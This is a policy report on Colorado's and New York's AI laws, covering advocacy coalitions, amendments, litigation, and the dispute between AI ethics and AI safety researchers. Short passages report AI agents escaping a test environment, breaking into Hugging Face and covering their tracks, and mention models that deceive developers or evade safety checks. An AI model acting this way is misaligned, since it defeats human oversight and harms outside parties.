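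Little had changed by the House hearing on 4 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records that the AFL-CIO, the Boulder Area Labor Council and the Alphabet Workers Union opposed the bill, and that the ACLU of Colorado was still asking for amendments. The only witness in favour represented January's Advisory Group, which was not an established civil-rights, labour or consumer organisation.

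Colorado's lobbying records give dates for each client's position, so unlike California's committee lists, they can show when a group changed its position. The table draws on FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Group | Position on SB 24-205 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Supporting from 1 May |
| ACLU of Colorado | Amending from 24 April |
| AFT Colorado (teachers' union) | Opposing from 13 April, amending from 6 May |
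| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing from 12 April, amending from 4 May, monitoring from 6 May |
| Teamsters Local 455 | Opposing from 12 April, monitoring from 8 May |
| Colorado Education Association | Monitoring from 24 April |

Consumer Reports is the only client listed as supporting the bill, and it registered a week before the final vote. Three unions dropped their opposition in the last few days before the vote. The House committee had adopted two amendments on 4 May and more followed on the floor, which may have satisfied the unions, but they may also have seen that the bill was going to pass.

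Advocates spoke more warmly of the bill after the vote. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology jointly welcomed its passage, and the center's Matt Scherer said the sponsors had taken stakeholders' input seriously before bringing it to the floor. So advocates probably influenced the text, although they had not drafted it and most had not endorsed it.

When Polis signed the law, Consumer Reports praised it but also called for changes. The law exempted AI that performs a "narrow procedural task" without defining the term, and Consumer Reports expected companies to argue that screening résumés qualified. It also wanted narrower protection for trade secrets and stronger enforcement.

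By the end of the year, thirteen organisations had combined these complaints in a joint letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). They urged policymakers to keep the law's broad coverage, notices, impact assessments, explanations and appeals, but to add a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems and let consumers and district attorneys sue. They also wanted to remove the presumptions and defences, to which Forseth had objected in April. The AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado and Teamsters Local 455 signed the letter about eight months after registering their opposition to the bill.

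The ACLU of Colorado signed too, although ACLU California Action had opposed AB 2930 that July. Three national signatories (Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and TechEquity) had supported AB 2930. Of the signatories, the ACLU and the American Association of People with Disabilities were the closest to civil-rights organisations in the usual sense. Most of the others were unions, consumer groups and policy organisations, so calling SB 24-205 simply a civil-rights groups' law would be misleading.

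In California, AB 2930 and SB 1047 competed for attention, but Colorado's discrimination law did not compete with a frontier bill. The nearest thing to a frontier rule was a provision in an early version of SB 24-205. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and to describe a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that built on it. The official summary of the enacted law includes no such duty, and the thirteen groups did not ask for one in their letter. But the provision concerned information for business customers, so a group could have ignored it without having any view on catastrophic risk. The groups' work in Colorado is good evidence that they cared about discrimination law, but it is not evidence that they had weighed frontier rules and preferred to do without them.

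### The governor's reservations and the delay

Polis told lawmakers that he was signing "with reservations". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), he asked industry leaders and others to fine-tune the law before it took effect so that it would not hamper new technology. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, which left a full legislative session for changes.

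Businesses and consumer advocates wanted to use that session for opposite purposes. The main attempt to amend the law, SB 25-318, failed. It would have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, removed some reporting duties and delayed the law to 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. Polis meanwhile supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

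In Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law*, the law's defenders argued that people rejected by an algorithm often have no recourse and may not know that AI was involved. They cited a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 adults in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the data. The survey is evidence of demand for two of the law's protections for individuals, but much weaker evidence of demand for impact assessments, which companies most wanted to avoid.

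Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to consider the law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators could agree only to delay the law's start until 30 June 2026. The groups lost five months of protection and won none of the improvements in their letter, but every duty in the law remained.

The law's defenders did worse in private negotiations. An earlier task force had argued in public without reaching agreement, so Polis convened a second one in the summer of 2025 that met in private. In March 2026 its members, including unions, consumer groups and business associations, unanimously approved a new framework. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) dates the governor's announcement to 17 March. Berrick Abramson, the task force's facilitator, later told senators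 that every substantive element of the framework was a significant compromise. Because the bargaining was private, it is hard to tell who gave up impact assessments, or what they got in return.

### The federal case against the law

In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Donald Trump used Colorado's law as an example of what he considered wrong with them. He warned that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the Justice Department's later intervention in the case as part of the same policy.

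That step followed a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against Weiser on 9 April 2026. The company said the law would make it abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). It also argued the law was too vague, burdened commerce between states and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

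The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. A court order paused enforcement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge once the Attorney General issued final rules or the legislature passed a replacement.

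The groups made their best answer to the charge about truth before Trump or xAI raised it. Their 2024 letter called many decision systems deeply biased and flawed, and asked companies to test each system's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. On this view, a résumé scorer that marks women down for years spent raising children inaccurately measures their ability to build furniture, and a company that looks for discrimination will find the error. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which signed the letter, described the lawsuit's constitutional claims but did not address the argument about truth.

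The answer works well when the trait that lowers a score is unrelated to the job. It is weaker when the trait predicts performance but is more common in one sex, because removing it could make the predictions worse. Colorado's law dealt with such cases through the word "unlawful", which let employers keep their usual defence that a requirement is job-related.

xAI's complaint about its chatbot, Grok, seems overstated for another reason. The duty of care applied to systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. Grok's answer to a question about the history of racism would have been outside it, although xAI would have had to tell users that they were talking to an AI. If a bank used Grok to rank borrowers, the duty could have applied, subject to the exemption for banks.

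### The replacement of May 2026

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. The Senate gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The working group had agreed on the bill's framework three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not produce the compromise, though it may have made legislators more eager to adopt it. Business leaders were also blaming the 2024 law for the software company Palantir's move out of the state.

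According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new act replaces most of the duties to look for discrimination with duties to give people information. The table compares the act with the 2024 law and the thirteen groups' letter.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | What the groups wanted | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Ban on discriminatory systems | Only existing discrimination law |
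| Impact assessments | Yes | Keep, and test validity | No |
| Notice that a company uses the tool | Yes | Keep, with more detail | Yes, but a public notice can be enough |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Explanation, correction, appeal | Keep, with more useful explanations | Description within 30 days, correction, human review |
| Exemption for small businesses | Yes | Close loopholes | No |
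| Protection for companies | Presumption and affirmative defence | Remove both | 60 days to cure, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Add consumers and district attorneys | Attorney General |

Suppose the résumé tool records a false three-year gap in an applicant's career and the furniture maker rejects her. Under SB 26-189, the firm has 30 days to describe the tool's part in the decision. She can have the gap corrected and ask a person to reconsider, but she cannot have her score corrected, because the act's right to correction does not cover scores, predictions or opinions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

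Companies no longer have to compare how often their tools pass people from different groups. A tool that passes men at twice the rate of women may hold accurate data on each applicant, and no applicant can see the pattern from her own file. The 2024 law gave companies a strong reason to look for it. SB 26-189 requires them to keep records for three years, which could help someone prove a case later, and sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in suits under existing discrimination law, but someone has to suspect discrimination before either provision is of use.

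The former allies divided over whether to accept this. At the Senate hearing on 5 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records, the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project supported the bill. Consumer Reports and Towards Justice, which had signed the 2024 letter with the ACLU, asked for amendments, as did the Data & Society Research Institute and several labour organisations. Nobody testified against it. The ACLU's Anaya Robinson called the bill an important step towards helping people understand how these systems shape major decisions, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). (Axios also has the Colorado Chamber of Commerce in support, whereas the committee's summary has it asking for amendments.)

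The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO and a local of the Communications Workers of America wanted to delete the 60-day right to cure. The AFL-CIO's Robert Lindgren said that workers would have fewer protections without the old law's assessments and reports. Data & Society asked for annual audits. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked for a private right of action because he expected far more violations than the Attorney General's office could handle. The final act included none of these changes, although the right to cure expires in 2030, despite a technology group's objections.

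The same article names three other AI bills then moving through the legislature. They dealt with chatbots, health care and psychotherapy, and none was a frontier bill.

The dispute then moved to the Attorney General's rules, which the act requires by 1 January 2027. His department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could use parts of it to evade responsibility. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology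 Act*, pointed out that this promise would not bind the department later.

Federal officials continued to use the 2024 law as an example after its repeal. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the 2024 law. As of early December 2026, neither act yet imposed duties on Colorado companies, and the new one was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

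## New York's RAISE Act and its discrimination bills

New York's legislature, unlike Colorado's, considered frontier AI bills and algorithmic discrimination bills at the same time. On 12 June 2025, the state Senate passed the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, and the New York AI Act, a discrimination bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The New York AI Act failed in the Assembly in 2025 and again in 2026.

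RAISE and the discrimination bills shared sponsors. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, also co-sponsored the New York AI Act, according to the New York State Assembly's *S01169 Summary*. Assembly member Alex Bores, his partner on RAISE, was the only Assembly sponsor of a second discrimination bill, the New York AI Consumer Protection Act, according to the Assembly's *A00768 Summary*.

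### RAISE as it passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that both houses passed, applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. It used the same thresholds for a frontier model as the final text of SB 1047. It also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model.

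The company with the $150 million model in the earlier example would therefore have had duties under RAISE. Most of them came from SB 1047: writing a safety protocol and publishing a copy, keeping records of tests, putting safeguards in place, and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from one of the kinds of weapon SB 1047 listed, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if done by a person, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

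The company would have had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of the company's controls could qualify before anyone was hurt, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Only the Attorney General could sue, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

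RAISE was milder than SB 1047 in several ways. Its duties began before a model's release rather than before its training, and it did not require an outside auditor or the ability to shut a model down.

### What changed after Hochul signed it

New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill after the legislature passes it (Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). When Governor Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025, she objected in a memorandum to its "broad compliance obligations" and lack of "adequate specificity". She wrote that legislators had agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

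The amendments to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced everything the act would have added to the state's business law. Much of the new text follows California's SB 53.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
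| Safety plan | Describes reasonable precautions that would reduce the risk | Describes how the company assesses and manages the risk; the company must follow it |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
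| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the office of Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, lists among the law's advantages over California's that it "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations. That is three times California's maximum but a tenth of what the legislature had passed in June.

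The 72-hour deadline also survived better than the list of events that trigger it. Suppose that a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The June text required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas under the amended law a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. (A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can still trigger a report without hurting anyone.)

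The amended law is tougher in other respects. Large developers must pay for the new office, file a disclosure statement with it every two years, and normally send it a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. But a company that spends heavily on training and has little revenue is now exempt from most of the duties. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, as an example.

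### The two discrimination bills

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Michaelle Solages sponsored the New York AI Act (S1169 in the Senate and A8884 in the Assembly). According to EPIC, which testified for the bill, companies that used AI in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or health care would have had to tell people beforehand and let them opt out or appeal. Developers and deployers would have had to undergo regular independent audits and report to regulators.

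The bill also contained a private right of action, which AB 2930 and Colorado's law lacked. If an employer had run an applicant's résumé through a scoring tool without telling her, she could have sued the employer herself.

The Senate passed the bill in 2025 with 51 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* (2025) records that the bill died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate in January 2026. The Senate sent it to the Assembly again on 3 June 2026, but the Assembly did not pass it before the session ended that month. The Senate version may already have lost its private right of action by then. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01169* (2025) mentions only the Attorney General as an enforcer of the Senate bill, while its description of the Assembly version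 still includes a private right of action.

The New York AI Consumer Protection Act (S1962, and A768 in the Assembly) made less progress. Gonzalez introduced the Senate version in January 2025, and LegiList's *S 1962* (2025) shows it in the Internet and Technology Committee a year later. Gonzalez chairs that committee, so she had probably decided to concentrate on the New York AI Act.

RAISE, the frontier bill, and the New York AI Act, the discrimination bill, shared some opponents. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both in a single memo, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. But the objections to each bill differed. Opponents of RAISE called its benefits "speculative" in a joint letter published by the R Street Institute (2025). The industry witnesses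 against the New York AI Act mostly complained about costs and lawsuits. Alex Spyropoulos of the trade group Tech:NYC argued that there were not yet enough qualified auditors, and he expected companies to choose ones who gave them favourable results.

### Who backed which bill

California's committee analyses list the supporters and opponents of bills, but New York has no equivalent. Evidence of groups' positions there is scattered across memos, testimony, letters and press releases. A group that wrote privately to Hochul about RAISE would not appear in these sources, so a group's absence from them is much weaker evidence that it took no position than absence from California's lists would be.

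The fullest record for the New York AI Act is *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), which covers a Senate hearing on 15 January 2026. Gonzalez wrote the bill, chaired the hearing and published the report. Oral testimony was by invitation only, according to the official notice, *Public Hearing* (New York State Senate, 2026), so the witness list reflects whom she wanted to hear from as well as who cared about the bill.

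Two unions, District 1 of the Communications Workers of America and DC 37, supported the bill, as did EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Consumer Federation of America. The NAACP New York State Conference supported its principles, as did the New Economy Project, which gives legal help to low-income New Yorkers, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), which campaigns and litigates for privacy. Corinne Worthington of S.T.O.P. thought the bill's audit rules needed improvement because the federal risk-management framework they relied on was not designed for auditing.

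Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP conference described a job-support programme for low-income communities. Its software had data showing that some applicants were late to work, and began to favour people who lived near the office. This excluded residents of Queens and the Bronx, although these communities made up 90 percent of the people the programme was meant to reach. Thomas argued that existing civil-rights law was inadequate because a system can produce such results without any intent to discriminate. This slightly overstates the problem, since a disparate-impact claim does not require intent. The witnesses from EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a better point, also raised in Colorado, that people can hardly use these laws if they do not know that software was involved.

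Hochul had signed RAISE four weeks before this hearing, which was about a different bill, so the hearing doesn't show that the witnesses had no interest in RAISE. Some of the same groups had appeared alongside its sponsor in May 2025, when Gonzalez announced a package of bills that included both RAISE and the New York AI Act. EPIC, S.T.O.P., Common Sense Media, the state AFL-CIO and the Public Employees Federation attended, but none of their statements in the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025) endorses RAISE by name. EPIC's Kara Williams praised Gonzalez for protecting people from discrimination, and the AFL-CIO's president thanked her for a bill on automated decisions by state agencies. The head of S.T.O.P. called for "real AI safety", but in a remark about Congress's proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

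The New York Civil Liberties Union set out its priorities before the Senate version of RAISE existed. In September 2024, Daniel Schwarz asked the Assembly on the group's behalf for rules on automated decisions in welfare, work, housing and other fields (*Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, 2024). He recommended two discrimination bills as models. The Digital Fairness Act would ban discriminatory tools in government and require a civil-rights audit before an agency uses a tool. The BOT Act would make employers publish impartial assessments of their hiring and monitoring software.

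Neither the Civil Liberties Union nor S.T.O.P. appears to have made a public statement on RAISE. It is unclear what the NAACP's state conference thought of it. It is also unclear whether the AI Now Institute or the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, took a position on either kind of bill in New York.

One piece of written testimony for the January hearing, *Testimony* (2026), compares the two approaches. It agrees that catastrophic scenarios "must be regulated", but faults RAISE for covering too little, because a law limited to such scenarios leaves out "real and current harms" to marginalised and working-class New Yorkers. It supports the New York AI Act and calls for defining a high-risk system by its use and audience, not by what it cost to train. Its authors are unnamed, so it is unclear how many organisations shared this view.

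### Parents and the campaign for RAISE

RAISE had a much more visible public campaign than the New York AI Act, partly because only RAISE reached Hochul. For six months it needed only her signature, so supporters had one person to write to and a deadline.

Transformer reported that by October 2025 RAISE had support from labour groups, start-ups, investors and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, and that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it in polling. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, also supported it, as did youth activists. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked dance workers to email the governor. The group wanted to protect dance workers' creative work from "theft and replacement". RAISE did not address this, but the group saw the bill as groundwork for stronger laws. It also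 told readers that RAISE protected whistleblowers and required third-party audits, provisions that the June text no longer contained.

Another organisation that campaigns against large technology companies, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), co-signed a coalition letter for RAISE on 17 November. The coalition wrote that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact when social media was first released". The Tech Oversight Project quotes the letter without naming the other signatories, so it is unclear whether any civil-rights group signed. This is a serious gap because a list of signatories would be New York's closest equivalent to a California committee list.

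On 12 December more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, wrote to Hochul. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organised the letter. The parents argued that technology companies had known that social media harmed children and done nothing, that the largest AI developers were now building their models into products for millions of minors, and that a company could still keep an extreme safety problem secret. They gave three examples of a "catastrophic failure mode" that RAISE would force a company to fix before release: a model that "encourages self-harm in minors", one that helps to make bioweapons, and one that evades its own safety checks.

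The bill's definition of critical harm hardly supports that first example, since one child's death would have fallen far short of the threshold. A chatbot that led 100 users to injure themselves seriously might have met it, because the June text did not require all the injuries to come from one incident. But the chatbot's conduct would also have had to meet the bill's test for a crime without meaningful human intervention. The amended law covers even fewer such cases, because the harm must affect more than 50 people in a single incident. The parents' case for testing and disclosure was reasonable, but RAISE would have done little about the kind of harm that had brought many of them into the campaign.

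Gounardes encouraged the comparison with everyday product safety, asking in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison made a bill about bioweapons and automated crime much easier to explain to voters. It also helped against well-funded opponents. The American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year, and Bores became the first named target of Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

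The parents had asked Hochul to sign RAISE as passed and assured her that it would not create a new bureaucracy. A week later, she signed it after a deal that removed the ban on release and added a new office.

City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) reports that the legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children in June 2026. The first, by Gonzalez and Bores, would stop chatbots from promoting self-harm to minors, offering them unsupervised therapy or simulating emotion to establish false companionship. Common Sense Media called it "a huge victory for kids and families". The second, by Gounardes, would impose a five-year moratorium on selling toys with chatbots in them. The New York AI Act failed in the same session.

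## Why many groups kept away from frontier bills

Soon after the Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) told CalMatters that the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She thought California's lawmakers had focused too much on existential risks to humanity and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would have preferred that they consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination. She also wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt.

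Hanna is one of the few researchers who have publicly explained why they think frontier rules are the wrong priority. Most of the civil-rights and legal-aid groups that backed AB 2930 but took no position on SB 1047 have not explained why. Her reasons may not be theirs, so it makes sense to judge the researchers' case on its merits before using it to explain why a legal-aid group took no position.

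### AI ethics and AI safety

The case for keeping away from frontier bills grew out of a dispute between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep advanced systems reliable and aligned with human interests, and many worry about catastrophe.

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter. It asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and others. All three objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown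 Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Others objected to the methods of AI safety more than to its subject. Four months later, Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They thought that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, did not dismiss those dangers.

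Vice President Kamala Harris tried to bring the two sides together that November, in a speech in London during Britain's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that AI-designed bioweapons and huge cyberattacks demanded global action. She then described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She proposed that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

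People on both sides were dissatisfied with her definition. Many had applauded the speech for mentioning current harms, but Brian Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that it still tied policymaking to "safe AI". Chen was policy director of Data & Society, which later testified on Colorado's replacement law. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, made the opposite complaint in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, saying that people preoccupied with diversity were deliberately confusing extinction with the question of who appears in generated pictures.

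The broad definition already had a precedent in American policy. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint had put discrimination and bias under its principle of "safe and effective systems". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that each should be judged on its merits. This definition seems right, but it does not help a legislature with time for only one hearing choose between hiring software and bioweapons.

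### Speculative harms and documented ones

Hanna and Bender gave the fullest version of the critique in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that AI was already causing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They called human extinction an "imagined potential" that companies supported with "pseudoscientific research reports".

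They distrusted those reports for two main reasons. First, OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check its claim that the model solved problems it had not seen before. Second, they believed that a language model produces fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, and they compared such models to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question.

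*Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ayrapetyan, 2024) applied the argument to SB 1047 the day after Newsom vetoed it. Evelina Ayrapetyan, a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had testified for AB 2930 that July. She described SB 1047 as a bill about "hypothetical future harms" and cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who considered the risks it addressed still largely speculative. Ayrapetyan wrote that the harms of decision software were "already well known".

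She also mentioned that some researchers put the chance of AI becoming superintelligent by 2040, and posing an existential threat, at 5 percent. The figure supports her view of which harm comes first, but it is poor reassurance, because few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

Supporters of frontier bills reply that conclusive evidence may arrive too late. Gounardes and Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, relied on the *International AI Safety Report*. In the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, they quoted its warning about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over general-purpose AI. The press release on the Senate's website about the act's signing quotes another report's statement that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

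Discrimination bills also try to prevent harm before it happens. AB 2930 would have made the furniture maker's supplier look for bias before the tool scored anyone. But regulators can study hiring tools that have already discriminated, and there is no record of mass-casualty attacks by AI for them to study. A frontier bill therefore has to rely on tests and expert judgement, the kinds of evidence Hanna and Bender trust least.

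Events in 2026 made it harder to describe the risks of frontier AI as "speculative". In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. A United Nations scientific panel published a brief on the incident in September. Wright (2026) reported in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* that the case showed that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous goals of their own, organise into hierarchies and try to cover their tracks. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, took that summer's reports as a reason to regulate aggressively.

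The break-in would almost certainly not have been serious enough to count as a "critical harm" under SB 1047. But it shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents and that outsiders can be harmed as a result, which critics could still call hypothetical in 2024. A legal-aid lawyer whose clients are losing jobs now still has good reason to put discrimination first, but that reason no longer justifies treating frontier risk as imaginary.

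### Whether catastrophe takes attention from present harm

In print, Hanna and Bender's article was titled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They thought corporate research was misdirecting regulators' attention, and Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026. She said companies were telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made the same complaint, giving data centres and AI in warfare as the neglected harms.

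The critics are right about California, at least if "attention" means news coverage. CalMatters judged that SB 1047 got more attention than any other AI bill of 2024, and Ayrapetyan complained that other important bills had gone largely unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that companies moved money from addressing existing harms to safety research. Lazar and Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The timing doesn't prove that the cuts funded the research, because companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money.

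Legislators' time is the resource that mattered most to AB 2930, but there is little evidence that SB 1047 took it away. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited AB 2930 to employment, and Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it. CalMatters counted nearly 100 companies among the bill's opponents, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, blamed the bill's failure on the power of tech capital, and neither she nor Bauer-Kahan blamed SB 1047.

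Ayrapetyan's best example has a similar weakness. AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data, originally covered all AI systems but passed easily after legislators narrowed it to generative AI, which suggests that the newer technology crowded out the older one. Yet Ayrapetyan attributed California's struggle to regulate decision software to the number of sectors involved and lawmakers' lack of expertise, obstacles that would have existed without ChatGPT.

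At least one official treated the two kinds of bill as parts of one programme. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, met the legislators who introduced AB 2930, SB 1047 and a bill on labelling AI-generated content. He told CalMatters that the three bills together would accomplish most of what the EU's AI Act aims to do.

Talk of extinction could still change what voters and legislators worry about, and researchers have run experiments to test this. But the evidence that distraction kept California from passing a discrimination law in 2024 is much weaker than the evidence that the bill's many opponents did.

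### Who pays for the concern and who frames it

Mitchell also objected that the pause letter's priorities and narrative about AI benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Gebru and Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person at most tasks, rests on values that trace back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, that they consider influential among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these people centralise power, build systems that harm marginalised groups, and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

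Hanna and Bender's book *The AI Con* (2025) calls people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that an executive who warns that a product might kill everyone is also telling investors how important it is.

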